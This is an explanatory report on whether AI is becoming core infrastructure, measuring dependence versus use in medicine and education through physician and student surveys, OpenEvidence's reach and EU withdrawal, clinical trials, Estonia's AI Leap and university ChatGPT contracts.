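# Is AI Becoming Core Infrastructure for Science, Education, Energy and Medicine, and What Does Dependence on It Mean for Safety?

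## What would make AI infrastructure rather than a widely used tool?

Infrastructure means the systems that other activities depend on, such as power grids, water mains, roads and the internet. Since about 2025, the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), policy groups and some of the industry's critics have described AI as infrastructure too. They mostly mean the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which doctors, students, scientists and engineers can reach through the same few services. If AI is only a popular tool, people could stop using it with some annoyance, but if it is infrastructure, losing those services would disrupt other activities the way a power cut does, and an error in one service could affect a great many people at once.

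The comparison between AI and electricity comes mostly from companies that sell AI or the chips it runs on. OpenAI (2025) called AI "an innovation as fundamental as electricity" when it announced a plan to bring ChatGPT to Estonia's secondary schools. Later that year, in *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI said it expected access to advanced AI to be on a par with electricity, clean water or food "in the coming years". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has described a future in which people buy intelligence "from us on a meter", as Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* reported in March 2026. According to CNA's *Tech bosses press G20 to build data centres, but split on risk*, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told ministers in September 2026 that AI is infrastructure just as water, roads and electricity are, and that every country needs to build it. Huang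 has a commercial interest in this view because Nvidia sells chips for data centres.

Groups that don't sell AI also use the term "infrastructure". *The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes AI as increasingly "an underlying infrastructure" for the United States and argues that the government should protect it as such. Its evidence includes a 2024 survey by the consultancy Ernst & Young, in which 64% of federal employees used AI applications at least several times a week. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and West, 2025), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, instead says that companies are positioning AI as "a disruptive new infrastructure" across science, education and healthcare, while the systems still invent facts and remain easy to attack. It argues that the industry wants this status,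 partly because public money tends to follow it.

### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also compare AI to electricity, but they emphasize how long electrification took. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates four things that people tend to confuse: invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use them), adoption (one person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider process in which firms, habits and laws change to suit it). Each has its own limits on speed, so models can improve quickly without society's use of them changing as quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns and regulation to keep the pace slow in hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes have serious consequences, and they expect the large economic effects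 to take decades.

The essay's historical evidence comes from the economist Paul David's work on electrification. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric power did little for measured productivity, and factory owners found that it brought them no great savings. The gains came once they rebuilt their factories around the production line, with new layouts, hiring and training. This history also suggests a point about dependence that the essay does not make. A factory that had only replaced its steam engine with an electric motor could presumably have switched back, but not once it was laid out around electric power.

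Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) in August 2024, but that this came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Use has since grown. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts self-reported use at 62% in May 2026, with about a quarter of users using it every day. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier version of that comparison, because computers were expensive while chatbots cost little or nothing to try, and because counting users leaves out how many hours they spend using the technology.

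Data on firms fit their view better. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a US Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, finds that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, and 57% of those used it in three or fewer. Even OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki (2026), who take rural electrification as their model for AI in *Built for broad benefit*, concede that electrification did not change every household overnight.

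*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, objects that gradual change proves little, since a slow transformation can still be different in kind from earlier ones. That is a fair objection to the word "normal", but it matters less here because electricity was normal in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense and still became infrastructure. Their argument is about the timing of change across whole economies. Change can be slow on average across a country even if a single clinic has already rearranged its day around an AI system and would struggle without it.

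### Infrastructure in research and in law

Star and Ruhleder (1996) give a widely used account of infrastructure in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*. They followed the building of the Worm Community System, a shared digital library for some 1,400 scientists who studied the nematode worm *C. elegans*. Over about three years, they interviewed and observed more than 100 biologists in 25 laboratories. Most of those they asked liked the system, but most had not signed on to it, and many used the general tools of the early internet instead. The system never became the field's central resource.

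Star and Ruhleder concluded that the useful question is *when* something is infrastructure, because the answer depends on who is using it and for what. For example, city water is infrastructure to a cook making dinner, but a plumber works on the water system itself. Star and Ruhleder list eight features of infrastructure. It is built into other arrangements, and people use it without having to set it up each time. It reaches beyond one site or event, newcomers learn it as part of joining a group, and it both shapes the group's working habits and is shaped by them. It follows shared standards and is built on older systems, as optical fibre runs along old railway lines. Finally, people notice it when it breaks.

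AI already shows several of these features. It arrived on phones, browsers and office software that people had anyway, which helps explain why OpenAI counted one active ChatGPT account for every four Estonians by early 2025. Breakdown is harder to fake than the other features. Infrastructure is a shared input that many different activities build on and that is hard to do without. A spelling checker doesn't meet this definition because its millions of users could manage without it. A hospital's only MRI scanner would be hard to do without, but it doesn't qualify either because it serves one kind of work.

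*Critical* infrastructure is a narrower, legal idea. Under the U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection*, which Congress passed in October 2001, it means systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", so vital that their incapacity or destruction would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Software can therefore qualify. The definition depends on the consequences of losing a system, not on how many people use it. The law also sets the aim that disruptions be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable" and as harmless as possible. It does not specify how severe an impact must be to count as "debilitating", and in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* still listed defining and identifying such systems among the enduring concerns. Whether governments should add AI to the official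 list is a separate question from whether anyone depends on it.

### From a doctor's question to the power supply

Suppose a doctor in a small clinic asks an AI app whether a patient on the blood thinner warfarin can safely take a certain antibiotic. The question passes down through a stack, the layers that an AI service depends on.

- **Application.** A medical software company wrote the app. It adds instructions, and perhaps part of the patient's record, and sends the whole text over the internet.
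- **Model.** The text goes to a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks and products. The company that runs the model and sells access to it is the provider. There are few of them.
- **Cloud.** The provider runs the model on computing capacity that it often rents from a cloud company.
- **Data centre.** That capacity sits in a building full of servers, with its own cooling and network links.
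- **Chips.** Specialised processors inside the servers do the arithmetic that produces the answer.
- **Power.** The building draws electricity from the grid or from generators on site.

The answer comes back the same way within seconds. Descriptions of the stack differ a little. NVIDIA's *Five-Layer AI Cake Conference Sessions* lists energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Americans for Responsible Innovation treats the power grid as a separate sector, except for equipment built specially for AI.

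Most failures look the same to the doctor, because no answer arrives, but the remedy depends on which layer failed. If the app's maker goes bankrupt, another app may reach the same model. If one data centre loses power, the provider may be able to send the question to another. If the provider withdraws the model, every app built on it is affected the same day. A halt in chip production would hardly affect answers at first, since the installed chips keep working, but it would limit capacity over months. A hospital with suitable computers could also run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. It would then no longer depend on the provider, but it would still need chips and power.

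Much of the AI in hospitals and power companies consists of older, specialised models that do one task, such as reading scans or forecasting electricity demand, and aren't built on a foundation model. Narayanan and Kapoor describe one such tool, which the medical records company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was drawing on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. A fault like this affects the hospitals that use the tool, while a fault in a foundation model could affect hospitals, schools and utilities at the same time.

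Statements about whole sectors, such as "the energy sector uses AI", can easily hide the difference because they cover both long-standing and recent uses. Americans for Responsible Innovation, citing a US Department of Energy report, notes that the power industry has long used machine learning on data from sensors and meters, while generative AI is a recent addition for work such as planning and permitting.

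### Use and dependence

Use is how many people employ a tool and how often. Dependence is how much worse the work goes when the tool is taken away. The second can be written as a subtraction:

*D(t) = Q(with) − Q(without, t)*

Here *Q* is the amount or quality of work done, and *t* is the time since the tool disappeared. A survey of users shows only that people have the tool and open it, so it doesn't measure either term on the right side of the equation.

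Dependence on a tool can differ from how much the tool improved the work when it arrived. Suppose a clinic wrote 20 letters a day by hand, writes 30 with AI, and would manage only 12 if it lost the AI, because the typist has left and nobody remembers where the templates are. The clinic gained 10 letters a day from the AI but now depends on it for 18. Dependence can also be smaller than the original gain, because staff may have learned something from the tool and do better without it than they once did.

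Headline figures for AI use can be very misleading. The American Medical Association reported that a majority of doctors use AI, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) points out that this figure includes transcription of dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Even a breakdown by task doesn't show how much doctors depend on AI, since a doctor who lost both uses might miss the transcription badly and the second opinion hardly at all.

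Surveys can also understate dependence. A demand forecast in a grid control room may have five users, while a few million people depend on it. People can also depend on something that is rarely used, such as an emergency generator that runs for a few hours a year. And if Star and Ruhleder are right that people stop noticing infrastructure when it works, those who rely most heavily on an AI system may be the least likely to mention it. Some never chose to use it. Brennan and colleagues complain that cloud companies automatically add AI features to their business customers' software and raise the price.

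### Five questions, and a hospital's electricity

Dependence becomes easier to judge when the questions are specific.

1. **Which function relies on the AI?** The answer should be a task, such as writing up consultations, and not "the hospital".
2. **What is lost after an hour, a day and a month?** Some losses are immediate and then level off. Others stay invisible for a week.
3. **What can replace it?** The substitute may be another AI system, an older program or people working by hand. It has to be ready, and it has to cope with the full load.
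4. **How long does recovery take?** Work does not return to normal at the moment the service does.
5. **How serious is the harm?** Delay, wasted money, injury and death belong on different scales, and so do ten people and ten million.

A large hospital, for example, depends on electricity for its ventilators, operating theatres, laboratories, refrigerated blood and drugs, and the computers that hold patients' records. If the power failed, the losses would depend on whether the substitute worked, roughly as follows.

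| Time without supply | The grid fails, the generators run | The grid and the generators both fail |
|---|---|---|
| An hour | A brief interruption; batteries carry the most urgent equipment until the generators take over | Ventilators run down their batteries; staff squeeze air into patients' lungs by hand |
| A day | The hospital postpones routine operations and arranges fuel deliveries | Blood and medicines spoil; staff move patients out; some may die |
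| A month | Reduced service, at the mercy of fuel supplies and worn machinery | The hospital has closed |

Recovery takes longer than the repair. Technicians must check equipment, pharmacists must replace spoiled stock, and hospitals may need weeks to complete the postponed operations. Electricity ranks at the top of the scale for harm because a patient on a ventilator can die within minutes if every substitute fails.

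The two columns also distinguish a need from its supplier. A well-prepared hospital can lose the grid for an hour with little harm, but it can hardly go five minutes without electricity. Similarly, a clinic might depend heavily on AI but only slightly on any one provider, if it could switch. Hospital engineers can answer the five questions with some confidence because they test the generators on a schedule. For AI, the nearest equivalents are real outages and experiments in which researchers take the tool away.

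## How much does medicine depend on AI?

Most American doctors now use AI at work, mainly to look things up and to write notes. If they lost those tools, they would mainly lose time. The risk to patients is greater where a hospital has organised its staff around an AI system, or where the AI stands in for a specialist the hospital doesn't have. Few researchers have measured what happens to care when a tool is withdrawn, so dependence has to be judged largely by how each tool fits into the working day.

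### What the surveys count

The most quoted figure comes from the American Medical Association, which said in a March 2026 press release that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices, more than double the 38% of 2023. Its full report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), supports a lower figure. Of the 1,692 physicians surveyed, 1,342 answered a question about which of 17 AI uses they currently incorporate into their practice, and 72% of those picked at least one. The association reached 81% by adding another 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered, and the report labels the total "awareness or use".

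The 2023 survey had no option for unsure doctors, so the fairer comparison of the share using AI is 38% in 2023, 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026. Growth is still steep, although the association also added uses to its list over that period. It didn't ask how often doctors used AI, so a doctor who translates one leaflet a month with AI counts the same as one who dictates every note to it.

The most common use of AI was summarizing medical research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Drafting discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes followed at 30%, then visit notes and billing codes at 28%. Only 17% used AI to help with diagnosis, up from 12%.

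Doximity, an online network for doctors that also offers AI tools, found much the same order when it surveyed 3,151 of its US members. Between spring 2025 and the following winter, the share using AI in their practice rose from 47% to 63%. Use for literature search rose from 22% to 35%, and for voice-based note-writing from 20% to 29%. Among the AI users in the later survey, 74% used it at least daily, which suggests a habit. Doximity warns that its members may not represent all physicians, and the survey's 15 specialties don't include radiology or emergency medicine, so it has little bearing on AI that reads scans.

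### OpenEvidence

A doctor with a question about combining warfarin with an antibiotic may well ask OpenEvidence, a free AI search tool for clinicians. The doctor types the question in ordinary language, the software searches medical journals and guidelines, and a language model writes a short answer with links to the papers. In *OpenEvidence*, an assessment for teaching hospitals in Louisiana, Paragi (2026) considers the company's licences for journals such as *The New England Journal of Medicine* a bigger advantage than its AI, because a competitor would have to negotiate each licence separately.

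Most figures on OpenEvidence's reach come from the company itself, and some are hard to believe. Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors*, which relays an NBC News report, repeats the company's claim that nearly 65% of US physicians used the tool in April 2026, across almost 27 million clinical encounters. The same report put the number of physicians at roughly 650,000. A month earlier, OpenEvidence (2026) had made a stronger claim, that a majority of practising US physicians used it daily.

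A study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026 allows a partial check. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital analysed 271 million questions that 952,008 clinicians had sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. According to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*, 556,200 of those clinicians were physicians. OpenEvidence's figures imply that the country has about a million physicians, so roughly 56% of them had used the tool at least once in those two and a half years. For most physicians to be daily users, about nine in ten of those who had ever tried it would have to use it every day.

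The claims about volume are better supported. In June 2026, 703,265 clinicians, including nurse practitioners and physician assistants, asked an average of 39.5 questions each, or nearly 28 million in total. But the check isn't independent, since OpenEvidence provided the data and employs three of the co-authors.

Doctors asked an average of 39.5 questions a month, or about two per working day. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that about half of the questions concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment, and 14% concerned diagnosis. Doctors often asked about fields other than their own, and about 70% of surgeons' questions had nothing to do with surgery. A surgeon who loses the tool can still operate, but may have to call a colleague about a patient's diabetes. Doctors are also less likely to notice a wrong answer outside their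 own field.

Doctors mostly signed up for OpenEvidence as individuals rather than through their hospitals, and drug companies and other advertisers pay for the service. Lohr (2026), in *Have a thorny medical question?*, reports that executives at Mount Sinai, a New York health system with 9,000 doctors, learned in a meeting with the company that a third of those doctors already used it regularly. Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026) reports that NYU Langone, another New York system, integrated the tool after its clinicians had started using it.

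A hospital can't plan for the loss of a tool it doesn't know its staff rely on. Formal adoption solves that problem but makes the tool harder to do without. In March 2026 Mount Sinai announced a link to OpenEvidence from within patients' electronic records, though the company gets no access to the records. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reports that in December the company offered hospitals across the country free integration with their record systems.

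The company has added other products. Paragi lists tools that transcribe visits, suggest billing codes and request insurers' approval for treatment. These feed into one another, so an error in a visit note can carry through to the bill and the insurance request. A clinic that used them all would also lose several functions at once if the company's service failed.

### Could doctors use something else?

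Other tools can answer the same questions. Researchers from NYU Langone and the University of Texas at Austin compared three general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the AI version of an older medical reference. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that the general models won on all three tests. On 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.4% and OpenEvidence 89.6%. On 500 items that measured agreement with expert clinicians, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 88 out of 100 and OpenEvidence 62.6. Twelve clinicians who judged answers to 100 real queries, without knowing which tool had written them, also preferred the general models.

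Both companies dispute the result. According to Spichak (2026), OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, alleged "data contamination", which usually means that the test questions were in a model's training data. UpToDate criticised the sample as limited and impossible to reproduce. Contamination is a plausible concern for the published exam questions, but less so for the real queries. Even if the scores overstate how well the general models perform, a doctor who lost access to OpenEvidence could get a usable answer elsewhere within minutes. Doctors may therefore depend on AI for quick answers without depending much on OpenEvidence.

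That holds only if the alternatives don't fail at the same time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenEvidence partner to bring medical AI worldwide* reports that Anthropic's models will support a version of OpenEvidence for about 100 countries. A doctor in one of those countries who switched from OpenEvidence to Anthropic's own chatbot might still be relying on Anthropic.

### Does the advice improve care?

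Losing AI advice can do harm only if the advice makes a difference to care. The best-known field study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), tested a tool called AI Consult at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. The tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checked the patient's record in the background as the clinician filled it in, and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Red meant a possible serious error, which the clinician had to look at before going on, but the clinician still made the decision.

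One study covered 39,849 visits in 15 clinics and compared clinicians who had an AI tool with clinicians who didn't. Independent physicians rated a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI.

Several things limit the result. OpenAI staff were among the co-authors. The physicians rated written records, so better record-keeping could have raised the ratings even if care didn't improve. Patients' reports of whether they felt better didn't differ significantly between the groups. The benefit also depended on Penda coaching clinicians to respond to the warnings.

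As the study went on, clinicians with AI Consult set off fewer red warnings in the first place, which suggests that they were learning to avoid the errors. If so, switching the tool off would not have brought every error back.

The evidence for OpenEvidence itself is thinner. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review with a search up to January 2026, covers eleven studies and describes the evidence as heterogeneous. Avvenire notes that a favourable study from the Mayo Clinic, an investor in the company, was based on five cases. In a small study of trainee doctors in Massachusetts that Paragi summarises, the answers scored 3.75 out of 4 for relevance but only 1.95 for changing a clinical decision. The tool mostly confirmed what the doctors already thought. By that measure, few decisions would change without it, although an average can hide occasional cases where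 the answer mattered a great deal.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* that researchers have mostly tested clinical AI tools on hypothetical or exam-style questions, although physicians ask these tools millions of real questions every week.

### Notes, scans and warnings

In AI note-writing, a phone or computer records the visit with the patient's agreement, speech recognition turns the recording into text, and a language model drafts a note in the clinic's format. The doctor corrects the draft and signs it.

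Doctors tend to like these "AI scribes", but the measured time savings can be small. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two products or to their usual methods. One product cut the time spent on each note by 9.5% compared with the control group, while the other made no significant difference. In Doximity's survey, three quarters of AI users said that AI had reduced their administrative burden. These findings are compatible, because a doctor may find it less tiring to edit a note than to write one. In the same survey, 49% of AI users said they had more capacity for new patients. A clinic that fills that capacity becomes more dependent on AI, because without it the doctors would not have enough time to write notes for all their appointments.

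Hospitals that use AI to read scans usually run it as specialised software connected to the system that stores the images. The strongest evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to the usual double reading or to a method in which AI scored each mammogram for cancer risk. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks to help them. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

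A screening programme would come to depend on AI if it reduced its staff to match that saving. Its radiologists would be doing 56 readings for every 100 they did before, so returning to double reading would increase their work by almost 80%.

Hospital software calculates risk scores from laboratory results, blood pressure and other measurements as staff enter them in the electronic record, and raises an alert when a patient's score passes a threshold. Epic's sepsis tool missed two thirds of cases, so a hospital may lose little if it stops working. Escobar and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied a more successful warning system, which Kaiser Permanente introduced in stages at 19 Californian hospitals. Nurses at a remote centre reviewed the alerts and called the ward when a patient needed attention. Among patients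 whose scores reached the threshold, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower where the system was in operation. The study wasn't randomised, and the nurses' work presumably accounts for some of the difference.

### Prescribing in Utah

In all of these uses, a clinician makes the decision, but Utah has begun to test AI that acts without one. The state lets an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. In October 2026 it added a pilot in which AI from another company, Nolla Health, issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

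Physician review becomes less strict in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews the decisions after they are made, and after that checks a weekly sample.

These stages test safety, but they also affect what happens if the AI stops working. At first, a doctor reviews every case and could probably write the prescription instead. Once doctors review only a weekly sample, the service needs far less of their time, so if the AI failed, patients would have to find an appointment elsewhere. That hardly matters for acne. Running out of blood pressure tablets is more urgent, though a pharmacist or an ordinary clinic can often solve the problem.

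### What would happen without it

For each use, the table gives what would be lost, what could replace the AI and the main harm. The entries are estimates.

| Use | Lost after an hour | Lost after a month | Substitute | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing notes | Doctors type | Free evenings, and appointments if the clinic had added any | Typing, dictation, another AI scribe | Wasted time |
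| Answering clinical questions | Quick answers | Some advice outside the doctor's own field | Another chatbot, reference works, colleagues | Mostly time; poorer decisions where specialists are scarce |
| Reading mammograms | Almost nothing | Prompt results, if there are fewer radiologists | A second radiologist | Later diagnosis |
| Warning of deterioration | Some early warnings | The same, less whatever staff recover through extra checks | Simpler scores worked out from pulse, breathing and blood pressure | Injury or death |
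| Renewing prescriptions | Almost nothing | Medicine for patients who can't get an appointment | A doctor or pharmacist | Depends on the medicine |

If these AI systems failed, only the loss of the ward warnings could plausibly cause a death on the first day. Kaiser's warning system is a specialised statistical model, so an outage at a chatbot company wouldn't affect it. The uses that have grown fastest since 2024 are looking things up and writing, which are the ones doctors can most easily do another way.

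Recovery times also differ. When an AI scribe comes back after an outage, a doctor can use it again at the next appointment. A screening programme that has fallen a month behind has to read the old scans along with the new ones, so some women will wait longer for a diagnosis even after the software is working again.

Losing an AI tool for clinical questions can matter more where specialists are scarce. Lohr describes Barbara Creighton, who treats complex cases at a community hospital in Fairbanks, Alaska. The hospital has few specialists and pays a large medical centre for consultations. Creighton now asks OpenEvidence many of the questions she would have sent there, which saves her time and the hospital money. As long as the arrangement with the medical centre lasts, losing the app would make answers slower and more expensive. If the hospital let the arrangement lapse, losing the app could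 leave a seriously ill patient without specialist advice, and the hospital would be worse off than before it had the app.

Well-documented cases of doctors losing a working AI tool are hard to find. One is from June 2017, when the NotPetya cyberattack disabled a dictation transcription service that Nuance ran for many US hospitals, and some went without it for weeks. The clearest recent case is OpenEvidence's withdrawal from the European Union and the United Kingdom in late April 2026. Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* reports that the company attributed the withdrawal to regulatory uncertainty about AI systems.

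El Español's *La principal IA de ayuda clínica se apaga en la UE* (2026) describes how doctors in Spain reacted when OpenEvidence shut down in the EU. Joaquín Rodríguez, who heads a gastroenterology department in Ciudad Real, found out in front of a class of doctors as he was about to demonstrate the tool. Others complained on social media and suggested alternatives, but the general feeling was that none was an adequate replacement. Juan Torres Macho, head of internal medicine at a Madrid hospital, was less troubled. He had used OpenEvidence for students' difficult questions, literature searches and occasionally a real case, and he pointed out that his generation had learned medicine without AI.

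El Español reported indignation but no delayed treatment or injured patients. That is consistent with the loss of the app having mainly slowed doctors down, but it is weak evidence, because nobody measured care before and after. Spanish hospitals also hadn't built the app into their work. Torres Macho said the hospitals weren't paying for such tools and had at most stopped blocking them. An American hospital that had put OpenEvidence into its patient records would have more to change if it lost access. It might also have more doctors who had never practised without AI. Researchers in Poland have already found signs of lost skill even among experienced doctors who used AI in colonoscopy.

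## How much does education depend on AI?

Almost all undergraduates in Britain and most upper secondary teachers in Estonia use AI, but few schools or universities would have to cancel a class if it disappeared. Students mostly rely on chatbots they found on their own. The programmes that governments and universities buy from OpenAI and its competitors are new, and many of the intended users seldom open them.

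### Students started before their universities did

*Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank. Of these, 95% had used AI that academic year, and 94% had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 89% a year earlier and 53% in 2024.

Both numbers are based on broad definitions of AI use. The 95% includes AI for hobbies and paid work, and the survey's examples ranged from ChatGPT to Google Translate and automatic captions on YouTube. The 94% includes anyone who had used AI even once to prepare assessed work. The most common use was having a concept explained, at 61%, and 12% had put AI-written text straight into an assignment. The institute has also added options to the question over the years, which can only raise the total. Kortext, which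 sponsors the survey, offers an AI tool for studying textbooks, so it benefits if AI study tools look normal. Still, EdSource's *California State University renews controversial systemwide contract with OpenAI* gives the same 95% for students who answered that university's survey in 2025.

A newer question, about how students combine AI with textbooks, web pages and lecture notes, comes closer to measuring dependence. 8% of the British students said they mostly used AI and rarely anything else, 29% used both but AI more, and 34% used the traditional sources more. The 8% would presumably have the most trouble if they lost access to their chatbot, though nobody has tested this.

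Teachers in Estonia have taken up AI quickly. *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the country's teachers' newspaper, Õpetajate Leht, reports that 95% of nearly 800 teachers surveyed in spring 2026 had used AI in their work. In a study from about the end of 2024, 47% had never done so. The two groups aren't quite comparable, because the 2026 survey was part of a national programme that gives teachers free AI accounts.

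Students have adopted AI faster than their universities have provided it. Only 38% of the British undergraduates said their university provided AI tools, up from 9% in 2024, and some of those who named ChatGPT may have meant just that they were allowed to use the free version. Most universities therefore have no contract covering the AI their students use, and no say in whether it keeps working.

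Sixty-five percent of the students agreed that assessment had changed a lot because of AI. That could equally mean more dependence on AI or less. CalMatters' *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* (2026) reports that many professors at California State University went back to handwritten tests in class to stop cheating, while others made ChatGPT part of the course. Only the professors who made it part of the course would have to change anything if ChatGPT disappeared.

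### Estonia's AI Leap

The most closely watched national programme is Estonia's AI Leap, named after Tiger Leap, which put computers and the internet into the country's schools in the 1990s. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research announced a plan for 3,000 teachers and 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 to start in September 2025 (*Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*, 2025).

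Teachers did start on time, and from August 2025 they had free premium accounts for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and training. Apolitical, a network for public servants, describes a pilot year that covered all 154 upper secondary schools and about 4,900 teachers. The pilot's budget was €4 million, half from the ministry and half from private partners such as the telecoms company Telia.

Pupils had to wait because schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal lessons. An amendment in December 2025 provided one, and in late January 2026 pupils got access to ITI, an app that runs on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for schools and universities. OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu adapted it to guide pupils towards an answer. A pupil who requests an essay on the Greek gods first gets questions about what the essay is for and whether time is short.

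By March 2026, 71% of teachers had activated their accounts, up from 59% in December. Over the same period the number of teachers using them each week rose from 1,456 to 3,523. (That is slightly more than 71% of 4,900, so the two counts probably cover different groups.)

Pupils were less keen. Ivo Visak, who runs AI Leap, wrote in a column for the public broadcaster ERR that about 12,500 of them had opened an account in the first year and 4,000 to 5,700 used it each month in the spring. They rated it 3.07 out of 5 and complained most often that it asked too many questions. In November, ERR News' *€2 million tender seeks developer of schools AI learning platform* put weekly use at about 3,200 pupils, or one in six of those with a licence. In March, just under half of 7,700 pupils had used it weekly, so weekly use seems to have fallen even though the programme had since expanded to more grades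 and vocational schools. The foundation behind AI Leap considers the November figure solid for a trial.

These numbers are useful for checking announcements. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) stated that ChatGPT Edu "now reaches over 20,000 students" in Estonia. That is about the number of pupils entitled to an account, and at least 60% more than the number who had opened one.

It is still unknown whether the app helps anyone learn. The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, so OpenAI is helping to evaluate its own product. More than 9,000 pupils are taking part, and the first substantial results are due at the end of 2026. Visak wrote that the data so far do not support claims of better results.

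AI Leap also commissioned a risk assessment from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics. It lists 12 risks, including a service failure that disrupts teaching, a price rise that the state budget can't easily cover, and a home-built replacement that is worse and less secure than a foreign one. A good alternative has already been hard to find. According to The Innovator's *Estonia's AI Leap*, the ministry wanted a European chatbot and negotiated with the French company Mistral, but Mistral's product wasn't ready.

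### What the contracts allow

Estonia belongs to a larger OpenAI programme, Education for Countries. When OpenAI (2026) launched the programme in January, it described the aim as embedding AI in "the core infrastructure of schools and universities". The other initial partners were Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates and Italy's conference of university rectors; Singapore joined in May.

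OpenAI reports wide use in some of these countries. In Kazakhstan, 44,000 active educators sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, about 34 each, or a little more than one a day. This use is regular but light, and most of them could probably manage without it. Neither of OpenAI's announcements gives the length of a contract or the terms for leaving one.

California State University (CSU), which has more than 470,000 students and 63,000 staff, is OpenAI's largest customer in higher education. It paid about $17 million for its first 18 months of ChatGPT. LAist's *Inside Cal State's big $17 million bet on ChatGPT for all* quotes the university's chief information officer, Ed Clark, as saying he wanted the flexibility to switch if something better came along. In May 2026 CSU renewed for three years, twice the original term, at $13 million a year.

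NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) reports that CSU signed the first deal without inviting bids, and that an internal planning document had described the partnership as a "huge branding" opportunity. Universities don't usually describe services they can't operate without as branding opportunities.

The first contract barred OpenAI from training models on anything that CSU's users typed or received. It also let CSU terminate the contract if an update materially reduced what the service could do. That right protects the university against a worse product, but it would not give teachers a replacement in the middle of a term.

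| Buyer | Length | Data | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia (AI Leap) | Ends February 2027; the next contract runs from March 2027 to August 2028 | No training on pupils' data | Open tender at the end of the term |
| California State University | 18 months, then three years | No training on users' content | First contract: CSU could terminate if an update materially reduced functions |
| University of California | One year from December 2026 | Faculty have raised privacy concerns | Ends after a year unless renewed |
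| OpenAI's other partner countries | Not announced | OpenAI promises "secure, compliant, and private" access | Not announced |

LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the University of California is paying $1.2 million to give all its students and faculty ChatGPT Edu. The contract lasts one year, according to 송 (2026), *캘리포니아대 교수진, 12월 발효 앞둔 오픈AI 챗GPT 계약에 “현명하지 않다” 반발*. Estonia's data protections go beyond a ban on training. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* describes a law that treats pupils' chats as private correspondence, which teachers can't read without consent, and a rule that the data must stay in Europe.

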